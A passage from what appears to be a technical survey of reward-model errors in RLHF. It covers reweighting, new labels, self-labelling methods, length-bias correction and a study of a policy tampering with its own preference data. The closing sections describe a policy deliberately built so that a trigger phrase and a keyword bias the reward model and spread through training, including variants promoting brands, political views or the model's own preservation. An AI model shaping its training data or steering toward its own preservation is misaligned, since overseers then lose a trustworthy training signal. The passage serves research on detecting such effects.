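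These gains are large, but reweighting probably didn't cause most of them. Exact weights vary too much for long responses, so Ackermann and colleagues cap each weight at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001, which makes the largest possible weight 1.002. A pair that the current policy is e^100 times less likely to generate still has a weight of about 0.9. The paper describes this power as roughly averaging the probability ratio over tokens, but averaging over responses of 106 tokens would require a power of 0.005 to 0.01.

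The ablations also support this interpretation. In single runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Updating the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. About two thirds of the three-round gain therefore required no new reward model. The rest could come partly from training against several reward models in turn, since each has its own random errors. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would have tested this, but the ablations don't include one. Win rates also didn't rise steadily with stronger weighting. They were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03.

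Even exact weights can only make better use of existing labels. If annotators favoured long answers, the reweighted labels would still favour them. If the old data contain no responses like the policy's new ones, reweighting cannot help. To compute the weights, developers also need to know the probability of every response under the model that wrote it, which rules out many public datasets.

### New labels or self-made labels

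Labelling the current policy's responses supplies the missing evidence. In the length example, new comparisons at a mean length of 2 would show the slope of −2 without any weights. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that the newest comparisons alone could prevent a collapse.

The number of labels needed depends on what the developer already suspects. Measuring the true value of a bulleted list with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 400 evenly matched comparisons between a list and otherwise similar prose. That is precise enough to detect the 0.3-point error in the earlier example. If nobody knows which feature causes the error, the developer has to refit the whole reward model. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 new prompts per round to do this.

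Two methods from 2026 try to update the reward model throughout training without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model's scoring layer. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring response to a prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then trains the scoring layer and its link to the policy on these pairs. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. Replacing the activations with random noise lowered it to 26.4%, so the activations seem to carry useful information.

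R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. But the trained policy didn't write the responses in those pairs, so they don't show whether the reward model got better at judging that policy's responses. If the reward model overrates lists, a list will often be the "preferred" response, and the update will reinforce the mistake.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose a more cautious method called SAVE. It predicts the average score for each prompt, treats responses scoring well above that average as good and those well below as bad, and ignores the rest. The reward model's mean accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% with the stronger of two policies. With the policy frozen, accuracy reached 76.5%. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, much as R2M does, gave 76.1%.

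The results were sensitive to small changes in design. Accuracy fell to 68.6% when the actual average score of each group was used instead of a learned prediction of it. The theory behind SAVE plausibly assumes that policy training exposes the reward model's errors. But finding responses that the reward model has misjudged doesn't reveal their true quality, and SAVE's labels come from that same model. The experiments also covered only small models and relied on automatic benchmarks and AI judges.

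### Taking length out of the score

New labels won't correct a preference that the annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces such a bias through training when the annotators' state at the time of labelling affects their choices. If the reward model learns a preference worth 0.3 points, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the favoured response's odds by about 20.

Length is the best-studied proxy. In the test set used by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, people preferred the longer response 58% of the time. Their method trains a small network to predict the score from length alone, then trains the reward model to match people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction.

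| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The ordinary Gemma model did worse than chance when people preferred the shorter response, but its overall accuracy doesn't show this. Scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly, so subtracting a fixed amount per token would penalize long answers too much.

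When the corrected Qwen model relabelled the data for DPO, the trained policy's average response shrank from 254 to 174 tokens, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. The method needs no new labels, but it assumes that length has no value of its own. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often have good reasons to prefer a more detailed answer.

The available remedies deal with different errors:

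| Remedy | Model can't represent r* | Proxy features | Unfamiliar responses | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight old comparisons | Helps where old data exist | No | No | None |
| Label current responses | Helps near the current policy | Only if annotators don't share the bias | Yes | Hundreds to thousands per round |
| Update on self-made labels | Unclear | No | Unclear | None |
| Remove the effect of length | No | Length only | No | None |

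### When the policy shapes its own preference data

Two-step methods usually treat the first step's data as separate from what the second step estimates. In preference-based training, the model to be trained often writes the responses that annotators compare, so it helps determine what developers can learn from the comparisons.

Suppose a model's good answers always contain a certain keyword and its bad answers never do, and the difference in quality is worth 2 points. The comparisons determine only the combined value of quality and the keyword. A reward model trained with a penalty on large weights may give quality and the keyword 1 point each, just as ridge regression split the effect in the refugee example. The policy can then gain a point by adding the keyword to a bad answer. More comparisons of the same model's responses wouldn't correct this.

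In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the others were worse and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst formed a pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. The imbalance was similar with human annotators, at 36% and 1.3%.

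Given two similar answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the version with the keyword 77% of the time. After training with either PPO or DPO, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Best-of-16 sampling raised it to 60%. Best-of-n sampling gave similar results with models deliberately built to promote brands, political views or the model's own preservation.

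A better reward model may not solve the problem. Four public reward models tended to score answers without the keyword higher when the content was otherwise similar, yet best-of-n sampling with them still increased its use. Among this policy's answers, the better ones contained the keyword, so even a perfect reward model would have selected for it.

The preference data can also affect other policies. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on these data, then used those reward models to train two policies that lacked the built-in link between keyword and quality. The keyword's share rose from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in the other.

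Repeated labelling eventually helped. In each of four further rounds, the team collected rankings on 2,560 new prompts, added them to the old data and retrained from the initial policy. The keyword still took over in the second and third rounds, spread more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed in the fifth, though quality also improved more slowly in that last round. The four rounds used 10,240 new prompts, twice the original number. Most of the new pairs had the keyword in both answers, so they contained information only about quality, which is probably why they helped.

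Three reward models designed to resist overoptimization showed the same trade-off. With two of them, the keyword appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the policies' win rates against the initial model reached only 64% and 70%. With the third, which averages the weights of several reward models, the win rate passed 90%, but the keyword appeared in nearly every answer.

The researchers created the link between keyword and quality deliberately, and whether it arises in ordinary training is an open question. It could matter even if it were uncommon, because when they mixed such pairs into ordinary preference data, a 5% share increased the keyword's use about as much as the original data had.

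Comparing answers that differ only in the keyword would separate the value of the keyword from the value of quality, and a few hundred comparisons might be enough. But developers would first have to know which feature to vary. The team's detection method looks for prompts whose answers fall into two distinct groups, one scoring higher than the other. It found the trigger phrase but had a false-positive rate of 56%.
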